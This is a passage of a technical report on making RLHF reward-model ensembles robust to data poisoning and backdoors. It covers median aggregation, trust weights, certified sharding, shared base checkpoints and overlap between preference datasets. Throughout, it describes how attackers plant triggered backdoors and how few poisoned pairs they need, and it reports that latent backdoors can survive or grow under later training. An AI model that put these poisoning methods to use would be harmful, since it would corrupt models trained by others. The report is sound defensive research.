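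With two corrupt members out of five, an attacker can set a bad response's combined score to the highest of its three honest scores and a good response's to the lowest of its three. The bad response wins if its highest honest score exceeds the good response's lowest. If errors are normally distributed, two corrupt members in the previous section's ensemble (σ = 1, ρ = 0.39) can raise one response by about 0.66 points on average and lower another by as much, enough to overturn a true lead of about 1.3 points. One corrupt member can overturn a lead of about 0.5. Planting a larger error doesn't increase these figures, though it would if the ensemble used the mean.

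When the same ensemble has no corrupt members, the median's typical error is only about 5% larger than the mean's, because most of the remaining error is shared across members. A developer who expects that a minority of the members might be corrupt can therefore use the median as protection and lose little accuracy if none are.

Members trained on different people's judgements are harder to corrupt together, but they may also disagree more, which gives a corrupt minority more room to shift the combined reward. A developer also can't simply discard the members that disagree with the rest. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) gives the example of a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions, whose feedback can look exactly like that of an attacker spreading misinformation.

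A median can also fail when each source reports more than one number. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies labellers who misreport their preferences to steer the policy toward what they want. Under suitable conditions, they gain nothing by misreporting a single quantity if the developer takes the median. But when each labeller's preferences consist of many parameters and the developer takes the median of each one separately, labellers may be able to manipulate the outcome.

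### Learned trust weights

Instead of fixing the rule in advance, a developer can try to learn how far to trust each source. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α to the Bradley–Terry formula for each source k:

P(source k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k · (r(A) − r(B))))

Training estimates the reward and the trust values together. A reliable source gets a positive value, and a source that labels at random gets a value near zero. A source that consistently reverses its preferences gets a negative value, so the formula flips its labels and makes them useful.

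Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit an honest majority and a lying majority equally well. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in every source, which makes the first training step a vote. Their method recovered the right reward in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable sources and one adversarial source, but never with one reliable source and three adversarial ones. In a larger test with ten sources, it succeeded about 99% of the time whenever reliable sources outnumbered adversarial ones.

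A backdoor would be much harder for this method to catch. The method assigns each source one trust value for all its judgements, so a source that gives false judgements only when a trigger is present would look reliable on nearly everything. Even when the simulated adversary reversed its preferences a quarter or half of the time, its trust value was near zero or slightly positive instead of negative. Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with context to future work.

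Weighting reward models by measured accuracy has the same problem. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy weights would also have given the poisoned ETH Zurich reward model more influence than the three clean models it outscored on that dataset.

### Counting origins instead of members

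One objection to diversification is that each additional source gives an attacker another target. Whether this is a problem depends on the rule that combines the sources. Suppose, for illustration, that each source has a single origin of its own and that an attacker corrupts each origin independently with probability 0.05.

| Probability that the attacker controls | 1 source | 3 sources | 5 sources | 9 sources |
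|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one source | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| A majority | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.0012 | 0.00003 |
| A majority, if all sources also share one component | 0.098 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

The first row supports the objection. If one corrupt source is enough to sway the result, as with the mean or the minimum, going from one source to five raises the risk from 5% to 23%. The second row applies to the median, where the same five sources reduce the risk to about 0.12%, roughly a fortieth of the risk with one source.

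In the third row, the sources also share a component, such as a base checkpoint, which the attacker corrupts with the same probability of 0.05. The probability of a corrupt majority is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012, or about 0.051. That is over 40 times the risk without the shared component, and adding members cannot bring it below 0.05. The shared component removes nearly all the benefit of diversification, even though the ensemble still has five members from five makers.

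The calculation treats corruption as random, but real attackers look for the easiest route, so it is also worth counting the fewest origins an attacker would have to corrupt to reach a majority of the members. In an ensemble of five that includes three reward models built on Llama 3, corrupting Llama 3 alone could be enough. If two members share a dataset, two others share a checkpoint and the fifth is independent, corrupting the dataset and the checkpoint would capture four members. The effective number of members can't replace this count because it reflects only ordinary errors.

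### Guarantees from splitting a dataset

A developer with only one preference dataset can still limit the effect of a few false entries by dividing the data into separate shards, training a model on each, and having the models vote. Each altered example is in only one shard, so it affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied this to HH-RLHF. They split the dataset into 20 shards, used DPO to train a policy on each, and had the 20 policies vote on every token of an answer. Changing one vote can shrink the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, no alteration of k examples can change the result as long as

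V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

With 20 voters, the largest k that can satisfy this is nine, which requires a unanimous vote. The table shows the share of test prompts whose first answer token has this guarantee.

| Model | 1 altered example | 5 altered examples | 9 altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% |

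A voting method with a run-off between the two leading tokens raised the figures for nine altered examples to between 42% and 62%. But even with the run-off, the part of an answer guaranteed not to change under nine alterations averaged about one token.

Many changes to an answer are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculated the share of prompts for which they could guarantee that an attacker couldn't force a particular unsafe first token. The share was at least 95% on all three models when the attacker altered five examples, and 26% to 55% when the attacker altered nine. An attacker who wants to affect many prompts has to use the same nine alterations for all of them. Under that constraint, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that any single attack would fail on more than 92% of prompts.

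Nine examples is few compared with the 212 conversations used in Rando and Tramèr's attack, which reversed a reward model's safety judgements. If those conversations were spread evenly over 20 shards, each shard would contain more than ten, and the guarantee would no longer apply to any vote. More shards allow stronger guarantees. In a separate experiment on choosing software tools, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples among 500 models, and the typical answer was safe against 249 altered examples. But running all the models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model without the extra training.

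They also tested a real attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee covers. For OLMo-1B, the trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 48.9 percentage points in a single model and by 5.7 points in the 20-model ensemble. The ensemble also reduced the attack's success in every other combination of model, target and sampling temperature. This may be because each shard's model had only 250 training steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and so learned less of everything, including the backdoor. An honest majority is an unlikely explanation, since poison at that rate would normally reach every shard.

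*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to make a correct prediction, no defense can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. The intuition is that above this limit, a random selection of n examples would usually include a poisoned one. The paper proves this for several simple classification problems. If the conjecture holds generally, splitting and voting is already close to the best possible defense, and the way to strengthen it is to use models that learn from fewer examples. A better base checkpoint helps with that but makes the result depend more on the checkpoint.

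The guarantee covers only tampering with the preference data, and only up to a fixed number of altered examples, however cleverly an attacker chooses them. It does not cover a backdoor in the starting checkpoint, which would reach all 20 voting models because they share that checkpoint.

The same counting argument would work for reward models. If a developer trained 20 of them on separate shards and rewarded the policy with their median score, nine altered examples could corrupt at most nine models, and the reward would stay within the range of scores from the uncorrupted models. The developer would have to run all 20 models during training, but not for every answer to a user. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) provides guarantees for reward learning itself, but for a much simpler model, a linear score based on features from an older language model.

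### Evidence from trained policies

A short literature search found no experiment in which researchers poisoned some members of a reward-model ensemble and then measured the policy trained on the combined reward. In the closest work, Hosseini and colleagues trained controllers for simulated robots and animals on preferences from four sources, one of which always reversed its answers. They used all four sources to train a single reward model, and there was no hidden trigger.

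In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target area. Three of the four reward sources were honest, and the fourth reversed its answers. When the reward model weighted all four equally, the arm almost never succeeded. With learned trust weights, it succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a controller trained on the true reward. When the fourth source answered at random instead, every method learned the task to some extent. In a running task, the method with learned trust weights scored about 800, while the best other preference-based method scored 570. The policy therefore depended on both an honest majority and a method that could use that majority to limit the corrupt source.

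## Reward models built on the same base checkpoint

Researchers usually build a reward-model ensemble from one base checkpoint and one preference dataset. This requires few resources, and the resulting ensembles reduce accidental errors. But an attacker who corrupts the checkpoint or the dataset affects every model in the ensemble, so the ensemble amounts to a single source as a defense against poisoning.

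### Several reward models from one checkpoint

The most thorough method is to fine-tune a complete copy of the checkpoint for each member. Each copy gets its own random seed, which sets the starting values of the new scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Every parameter can end up different across the copies, although they all start from the same checkpoint.

Training adapters takes fewer resources than full fine-tuning because the developer freezes the original model and trains only small matrices added to its layers. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts about 4.2 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter adjusts two 2,048-by-32 matrices, or about 131,000 numbers, about 3% as many. Each member of the ensemble has its own adapters on the same frozen model.

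The method that takes the least compute gives each member its own output head, the final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. The members share all other layers, so a single pass through the model produces all their scores.

### Ten heads on one Gemma model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, built ten reward models in this way from Gemma-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. They first trained the whole model with one head on about 50,000 preference pairs. Then they froze everything except that head, attached nine more, and trained all ten on the same dataset. Each head has 2,048 parameters, so the ten reward models have 20,480 separately trained parameters, roughly one in 100,000 of the model's total.

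The arithmetic of this design shows how little the members can differ. For each response, the frozen model computes a list z of 2,048 numbers. Head j multiplies these by its own weights w_j and adds up the results:

r_j = w_j · z

The average of the ten scores is therefore

R = (w₁ · z + … + w₁₀ · z)/10 = w̄ · z

where w̄ is the average of the ten sets of weights. A single reward model with the head w̄ would give exactly the same scores. Averaging still helps, because w̄ contains less random noise than any one head, but the result is one ordinary reward model.

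Suppose a corrupted base gives a bad response the same z as a good one whenever a trigger is present. All ten heads then score the two responses equally, whatever their weights, so no aggregation rule can separate them.

Poisoned preference data would also reach every member. The 50,000 pairs came from a mixture of public datasets that included HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Researchers have used all three in poisoning experiments. False entries in any of them could have shaped the shared representation during the first stage and then all ten heads during the second.

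The heads still gave different scores. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of the ten scores for a good response averaged between 4.2 and 5.6 on the four parts of the original RewardBench test. Much of this variance came from some heads scoring higher overall than others, which doesn't affect policy training. Banerjee and colleagues also measured the variance of the gap between the better and the worse response, which averaged 2.37 on ordinary chat and 0.09 on reasoning. An ensemble's raw scores can therefore look diverse even when its members' preferences are almost identical.

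This kind of ensemble still helps against noise in training. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained 80 policies from GPT-2 with a standard method, using the average score of a ten-head Gemma ensemble. They trained another 80 with a cautious method that keeps the policy closer to its starting point wherever the heads disagree. Judged by a larger reward model, the standard method had an estimated 29% chance of producing a policy worse than the untrained one, compared with 5% for the cautious method.

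### How well disagreement predicts error

The cautious method works only to the extent that ensemble members disagree where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with ensembles whose members were fully fine-tuned copies of one small language model. Each member had a new scoring layer and was trained on its own random selection of human comparisons between summaries.

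To know the right answers exactly, they trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained the ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. With three members, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25. With 42 members it rose to 0.36, the highest value in the experiment, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Giving the members different selections of the data made no statistically significant difference.

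Disagreement was too weak a signal to help choose training data. When Gleave and Irving used it to select 4,096 comparisons, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so a summary given a 70% chance of being preferred was preferred about 70% of the time. The ensemble was poor only at identifying which predictions were uncertain because it had learned too little.

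Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same model, and they suggested training several language models from scratch. They did not test that explanation. They also worked only on summaries, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### Ensembles and random label noise

The results were more encouraging when researchers used ensembles to train policies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* studied what happens when a policy's score keeps rising while its real quality falls. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the standard of quality and labelled the preference data. The ensemble consisted of five much smaller Pythia models, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. They were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, the researchers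 reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles improved the final quality of the chosen answers by up to about 30% over single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Quality never declined under the minimum or the penalized mean, but it eventually did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, even the minimum and the penalized mean needed a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01) to prevent the decline. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the policy.

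An ensemble that can cope with 25% wrong labels might seem well prepared for an attacker who corrupts 1%, especially since all five members learned from the same wrong labels. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that judges always prefer one type of answer to another, and that someone then reverses a random fraction ε of their labels. The score gap that best fits the data is

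log((1 − ε)/ε)

For ε = 0.25, this is log 3, or about 1.1 points. Random label reversals shrink the better answer's lead, but the worse answer doesn't score higher until more than half of the labels are reversed. The reversals also follow no rule that a model could apply to new responses. Their effect on each ensemble member depends partly on its random seed, and averaging across members can reduce that variation.

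An attacker can instead concentrate the false labels on pairs that contain a trigger. If all of these labels are reversed, ε is 1 for those pairs, and the best-fitting gap goes to negative infinity. The triggered pairs can be a tiny part of the dataset because few clean pairs contradict them. They also form a regular pattern that a reward model can learn like any genuine preference, so five members with different seeds will all tend to learn it.

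In the experiment with noisy labels, the ensemble coped with roughly 11,500 false labels. Rando and Tramèr needed only 212 to plant their backdoor in a reward model. The datasets and models were different, so the two numbers don't measure exactly how much more harmful planted labels are than noisy ones, but they show that the total share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the danger from a planted rule.

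### Members that differ from pretraining on

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the more expensive experiment that Gleave and Irving had suggested. At Google, they pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs used different random starting values and different samples of one large collection of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

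On ordinary test pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. They differed much more when choosing the best of 16 answers. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half of the time, on both summarization and helpful-assistant tasks. Models from the same run tended to overrate each other's choices, while models from other runs gave those choices clearly lower scores. The difference persisted at the largest model size.

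Ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs therefore did better than ensembles of five from one run. The table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the policy before alignment, for the largest models on the summarization task.

| Source of the reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tunings of one pretrained model | 87.3% |
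| One fine-tuning of each of five pretrained models | 90.0% |

A still larger T5 reward model judged these comparisons. It was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model from another family. Its ratings also favored ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning. For the helpful assistant, they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-N sampling.

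Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the diverse ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Policies trained against individual reward models showed the same patterns, so combining the models did not correct these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that once a policy's outputs are far from the examples in the preference data, all the reward models extrapolate incorrectly in the same way.

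None of these errors were caused by an attacker. Separate pretraining has one clear advantage against an attacker, because tampering with one saved checkpoint affects only the reward models built on it. Different pretraining seeds also make errors less similar, but the five T5 models still came from one team, one code base and one collection of text, and their fine-tuned versions learned from one preference dataset. Poisoned pages that were common enough in the web text could have entered all five samples.

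### What reward models inherit from their base

A reward model inherits a trait from its base checkpoint only if preference training doesn't erase it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much survives in ten leading public reward models from five developers. Six were based on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2, and the models ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

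The researchers had each model score single words as answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions were about the best thing and half were about the worst. Psychologists had already sorted the words into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual achievement, while "communion" words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

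Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so familiarity with the words does not by itself explain the difference. The effect size was medium by the usual statistical convention. On average, the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma models included five about communion and none about agency, while those for the Llama models included 3.7 and 2.3. The two groups also differed in how they ranked words about authority, fairness, care, loyalty and sanctity.

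An earlier paper by members of the same team, from 2025, attributed 27% of the variance in the differences between reward models' word rankings to the choice of base model. In one case, a developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, and the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" while the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom". The 27% figure describes word rankings, so it doesn't measure how much of their error two reward models share, or how much of a backdoor would pass from a base model to the models built on it.

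To find out where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models underneath. Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to the words, both before and after instruction tuning. The weighting formula for a trained policy makes it possible to express this as a reward. Solved for r, the formula gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama:

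r(x, y) = λ · log(p_Llama(y | x) / p_Gemma(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

Very unlikely words can produce enormous ratios, so the researchers weighted each word by its average probability under the two models. They compared Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap generally widened as the models got larger.

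The ten public reward models differed in many ways besides their base, so the team also trained its own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings and preference data for both. The gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then held steady. Changing the preference dataset had little effect, but adding data narrowed the gap. In tests with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, it took about 100,000 to bring the two reward models close together. At the five minutes of human work per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed, 100,000 pairs would take one person about four years.

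Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favored communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between Qwen and the other two remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strongly. Their training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences as well.

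These controlled runs used adapters, and full fine-tuning might have erased more of the base model's influence. However, the public reward models, whose makers used several training methods, showed the same difference. Single-word answers are a narrow test of models that normally score whole paragraphs, although the 2025 paper found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers.

### From inherited tastes to inherited backdoors

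Christian and colleagues showed that traits of a base checkpoint pass into its reward models and can survive training on tens of thousands of clean preference pairs. Nobody had planted anything in the models they studied, so their experiments don't show that a backdoor would do the same.

In one respect, a backdoor should survive reward-model training more easily than a bias toward freedom. Training can correct the bias because preference data contain many answers that touch on independence or family, but clean data contain no trigger, so training on them does not directly push the model to change its response to one. However, a backdoor in a language model usually affects which words the model writes, and a developer who turns it into a reward model removes the layer that chooses words. The backdoor would then influence scores only if the trigger also changed the internal representation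 in a way that the new scoring layer associated with quality.

Late-2026 experiments on policies show that later training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* planted a behavior in two language models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, so faintly that it appeared in at most 0.2% of their answers. After reinforcement learning on clean tasks, it appeared in 40% to 98% of answers to prompts like those used in training, and in 13% to 30% of answers to unfamiliar ones. The behavior became more common because it helped the models answer correctly, which earned them more reward. When the researchers planted it more weakly in Qwen3-8B, the same amount of training did not bring it out. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) also found that a backdoor outlasted reinforcement learning, but there the attacker carried out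 both stages of training, so the result is weaker evidence about what happens when an honest developer starts from a poisoned checkpoint.

Applying these results to reward models is an inference. It seems plausible that a backdoor would survive reward model training, since the agent in *Malice in Agentland* kept its backdoor through training that never penalized it, and clean preference data might not penalize a backdoor either. The backdoor is less likely to grow stronger. A reward model learns to predict labels and earns no reward of its own, so a planted trait would probably have to help predict the labels to become stronger. Researchers could settle the question by planting a backdoor in a base checkpoint, training several reward models from it on clean data, and measuring whether the trigger changes all their scores.

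Until then, a cautious developer has reason to count reward models with the same base as one source, though this may lead to more variety than necessary.

### The case for sharing a base

The main argument for using one base is that it saves computation and storage. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours on four graphics processors to train their first complete reward model and only 7 more for the ten heads. Fine-tuning ten complete models at the same rate would have taken about 510 hours instead of 58. The models would also have taken up about 90 gigabytes of storage instead of 9, and every response would have needed ten passes through a model instead of one.

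Much of this saving comes from sharing computation among the members, so a developer who fine-tunes five complete copies of one checkpoint already misses out on it. Replacing those copies with five models of similar size from different families doesn't have to increase the training time or the number of passes. The developer doesn't have to pay for pretraining either, because companies have already published the checkpoints. The switch mostly adds engineering work, such as supporting several model formats and putting the scores on a common scale.

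An ensemble that uses the median may also not need a separate base for every member. Five members can be split across three bases so that no base supplies more than two, and an attacker who corrupts a single base then can't control a majority. By Banerjee and colleagues' figures, training three Gemma-sized models with a few heads each would take about 174 hours, compared with 255 hours for five complete fine-tunings of one model. Members that share a base would still make very similar mistakes even without poisoning, so this arrangement would improve ordinary accuracy less than five separate bases would.

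A more serious objection to using different bases is that quality may suffer. If one base is clearly better than the others, members built on the weaker ones may judge less accurately. Different bases also bring different values, as the contrast between Llama and Gemma shows, so clean members disagree more and a poisoned minority can sway the result more easily. For similar reasons, developers prefer to train every member on all the preference data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* did so because reward models trained on less data perform worse, even though splitting the data would have limited how many members each false entry could affect.

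A developer might also want the reward model to share a base with the policy, on the theory that it will better judge the kind of text the policy writes. A match isn't essential, since Eisenstein and colleagues improved a PaLM 2 policy with T5 reward models, and Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 policies with Gemma heads. Neither team compared matched with unmatched pairs, so their results don't show whether a match would have worked better.

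If the policy and a reward model share a poisoned base, that base could produce both the planted behavior and a reward model that favors it. This would remove the safeguard that a clean reward model provided in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiment. A developer who uses the policy's base for some ensemble members can keep that safeguard by building most of the ensemble on other bases.

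## Independently collected preference data

Building reward models on different base checkpoints doesn't help if an attacker has corrupted the preference data they all learn from. Giving each reward model its own data would address this, but two public preference datasets with different names, publishers and sizes can contain the same judgements, because the makers of these datasets borrow heavily from one another.

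### Five parts that datasets can share

A preference dataset has five parts, and two datasets can share any of them:

- the prompts
- the candidate responses to each prompt
- the labellers, whether people or AI models, who decide which response is better
- the instructions that tell the labellers what "better" means
- any later filtering or relabelling

Two datasets are fully independent if they share none of the five parts. Few public datasets meet that standard, so it is more useful to ask what an attacker could do through each shared part. An attacker who controls only the labels can reverse judgements but can't insert a trigger into the text. One who supplies only prompts or responses can insert a trigger, but an honest labeller will still reject the bad response. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor required control of both text and labels, because the reward model had to be trained on comparisons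 in which the trigger was present and the bad response won. An outsider who contributes finished records has that control. A corrupt filter can do harm just by deleting honest records that contradict false ones.

The table compares three widely used datasets. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes how it differs from others. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes UltraFeedback, a larger dataset with AI labels. HelpSteer2 comes from Nvidia, and its makers document every stage of its collection in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

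| Part | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Conversations between people and an AI assistant | About 64,000 from public collections, including ShareGPT | Over 95% from ShareGPT |
| Responses | Language models of one family | Four per prompt, from four different models | 86% from Nvidia's own models, 8% from Mixtral, 6% from people |
| Labellers | People | GPT-4 | About 1,000 people in the United States |
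| Instructions | Prefer helpful and harmless responses | Rate instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness | Rate helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity |
| Filtering | Later users made filtered copies | Later users made filtered copies | Nvidia and its contractor discarded about half of all ratings |

UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 both take prompts from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. An attacker could post conversations containing a trigger, and both datasets might pick them up. But HelpSteer2 kept only the users' side of each conversation, and both datasets got their responses and labels elsewhere, so the posts alone would not cause bad responses to be rated above good ones.

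HelpSteer2 also has a less visible connection to HH-RLHF. About 29% of its samples are longer conversations, in which the assistant replied at least once before the response that people judge. For licensing reasons, Nvidia replaced ChatGPT's original versions of these earlier replies with new ones from its own model, which it had trained partly on HH-RLHF conversations. The model wrote 16 candidates for each reply, and one of the three scores used to choose among them came from a reward model trained only on HH-RLHF. Poison in HH-RLHF could therefore have affected some of the text in HelpSteer2, but it could not have changed the labels directly, because people judged only the final response. For most purposes, the two datasets are still separate sources.

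### Cleaned copies and new pairings

Many preference datasets are derived from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated each response separately. A Bradley–Terry reward model needs pairs, so users have to binarize the ratings, which means converting them into pairs with a winner and a loser. Taking a single pair for each prompt gives a little over 60,000 pairs. Dong and colleagues instead used every pair of responses with different ratings, which gave 340,025. Reward models trained on these two versions would have learned from the same GPT-4 ratings. The larger version can also multiply an error, because each response appears in up to three pairs, and one falsely high rating can make it win all three.

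Cleaning doesn't create a second source either, since a cleaned copy is a subset of the original. Relabelling can do more, because a new labeller's judgments replace the original false labels, although any planted text remains. The new labeller must not have learned from the old labels, a condition that is easy to miss.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They scored every response with a reward model that Dong and colleagues had built from Llama 3. In four of the five datasets, the recorded loser scored higher than the recorded winner in 20% to 30% of pairs. The researchers then combined the datasets into UltraMix, keeping only pairs in which the recorded winner scored higher. UltraMix has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the best of the original datasets, and policies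 trained on it did better on benchmarks.

The reward model that Djuhera and colleagues call independent was trained on HH-RLHF, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and UltraFeedback itself. If an attacker had planted false pairs in UltraFeedback, the reward model could have learned the planted rule and let those pairs through. Because the reward model was used as a filter, HH-RLHF also influenced UltraMix, even though it is not one of the five datasets UltraMix draws from. The researchers reached similar conclusions with a second reward model, which makes it less likely that the first model's scores were unusual, but both could still have learned the same poison from any training data they shared.

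### Mixtures with common ingredients

Shen and colleagues observe that researchers often train reward models on a few public datasets. Many developers now mix these datasets, and the mixtures overlap.

Dong and colleagues assembled the RLHFlow mixture from ten datasets with about 849,000 pairs in total. UltraFeedback supplies 40% of the pairs. Another 28% come from HH-RLHF, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and part of PKU-SafeRLHF, all of which researchers have poisoned in experiments. TuluDPO, the largest dataset in Djuhera and colleagues' audit, has about 273,000 pairs from at least seven sources, again including UltraFeedback. The audit also covered a mixture of about 44,000 pairs called ORPO. Much of it comes from the company Argilla, which also made three of the ten datasets in the RLHFlow mixture. UltraMix draws on TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback, and its makers had to remove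 duplicates because so much of UltraFeedback was also in TuluDPO.

A developer might train one reward model on the RLHFlow mixture, one on TuluDPO and one on UltraMix, and reward the policy with their median score. The three datasets have different makers and sizes, but false pairs in UltraFeedback could reach all three reward models, leaving the median without a clean majority. Training on shared data also makes reward models built from different base checkpoints more alike, as the experiments with Llama and Gemma reward models showed.

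Mixtures are also hard to repair. According to Djuhera and colleagues, TuluDPO takes samples from earlier mixtures without recording details for each one. A developer who learned that one source dataset was corrupt would have trouble finding all the records that came from it.

Licensing narrows the choice further. The companies behind models such as GPT-4 forbid customers from using the output to build competing models, so a business may have to avoid datasets with GPT-4 labels. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia list three general-purpose alternatives that predate their own dataset, including HH-RLHF. Businesses that avoid GPT-4 labels for legal reasons may therefore still end up relying on the same source of preference data.

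### Pooling and diversifying

A developer with several datasets can either merge them and train one reward model (pooling) or train a separate reward model on each and combine the scores (diversifying).

Pooling is popular because it improves quality. Dong and colleagues compared a reward model trained on four datasets with one trained on all ten, which included more mathematics, code and safety data. The first scored 55.0% on the safety part of RewardBench and the second scored 87.8%, though the second also had a newer base checkpoint. But pooling exposes the reward model to corruption in any of the datasets. If each of ten datasets independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 40%.

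Clean data from the other nine would weaken an attack that needs a certain share of the data, but not one that needs a certain number of false examples. Rando and Tramèr's results on reward models suggested that the share matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number matters for language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the largest over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

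Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. For all three sizes, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once there were between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is at least 5% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. According to a formula they fitted to the results, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs by only about five. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate. The backdoor was also fairly easy to weaken, since about 100 further examples that taught the opposite behavior brought its success rate below 30%.

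Souly and colleagues did not test reward models, which learn from comparisons rather than by imitating text, so the question remains open for preference data. The answer affects how much pooling helps. Suppose there are five datasets of equal size, and m false pairs are enough to plant a backdoor in a reward model trained on any one of them. The table shows what an attacker would need.

| Method | If the number of false pairs matters | If their share matters |
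|---|---|---|
| One reward model trained on all five datasets | m, in any one dataset | 5m, which can all be in one dataset |
| Five reward models combined by the median | m in each of three datasets | m in each of three datasets |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, pooling the datasets gives no protection. The 212 conversations that Rando and Tramèr corrupted would be 0.025% of the RLHFlow mixture, and they might still be enough. If success depends on the poisoned share of the data, pooling does help, and the attacker needs more false pairs in total than against five separate reward models. But one corrupt dataset could still supply all of them. With five separate models, poison in a single dataset can move the median score only within the range set by the unpoisoned models, no matter how much poison there is.

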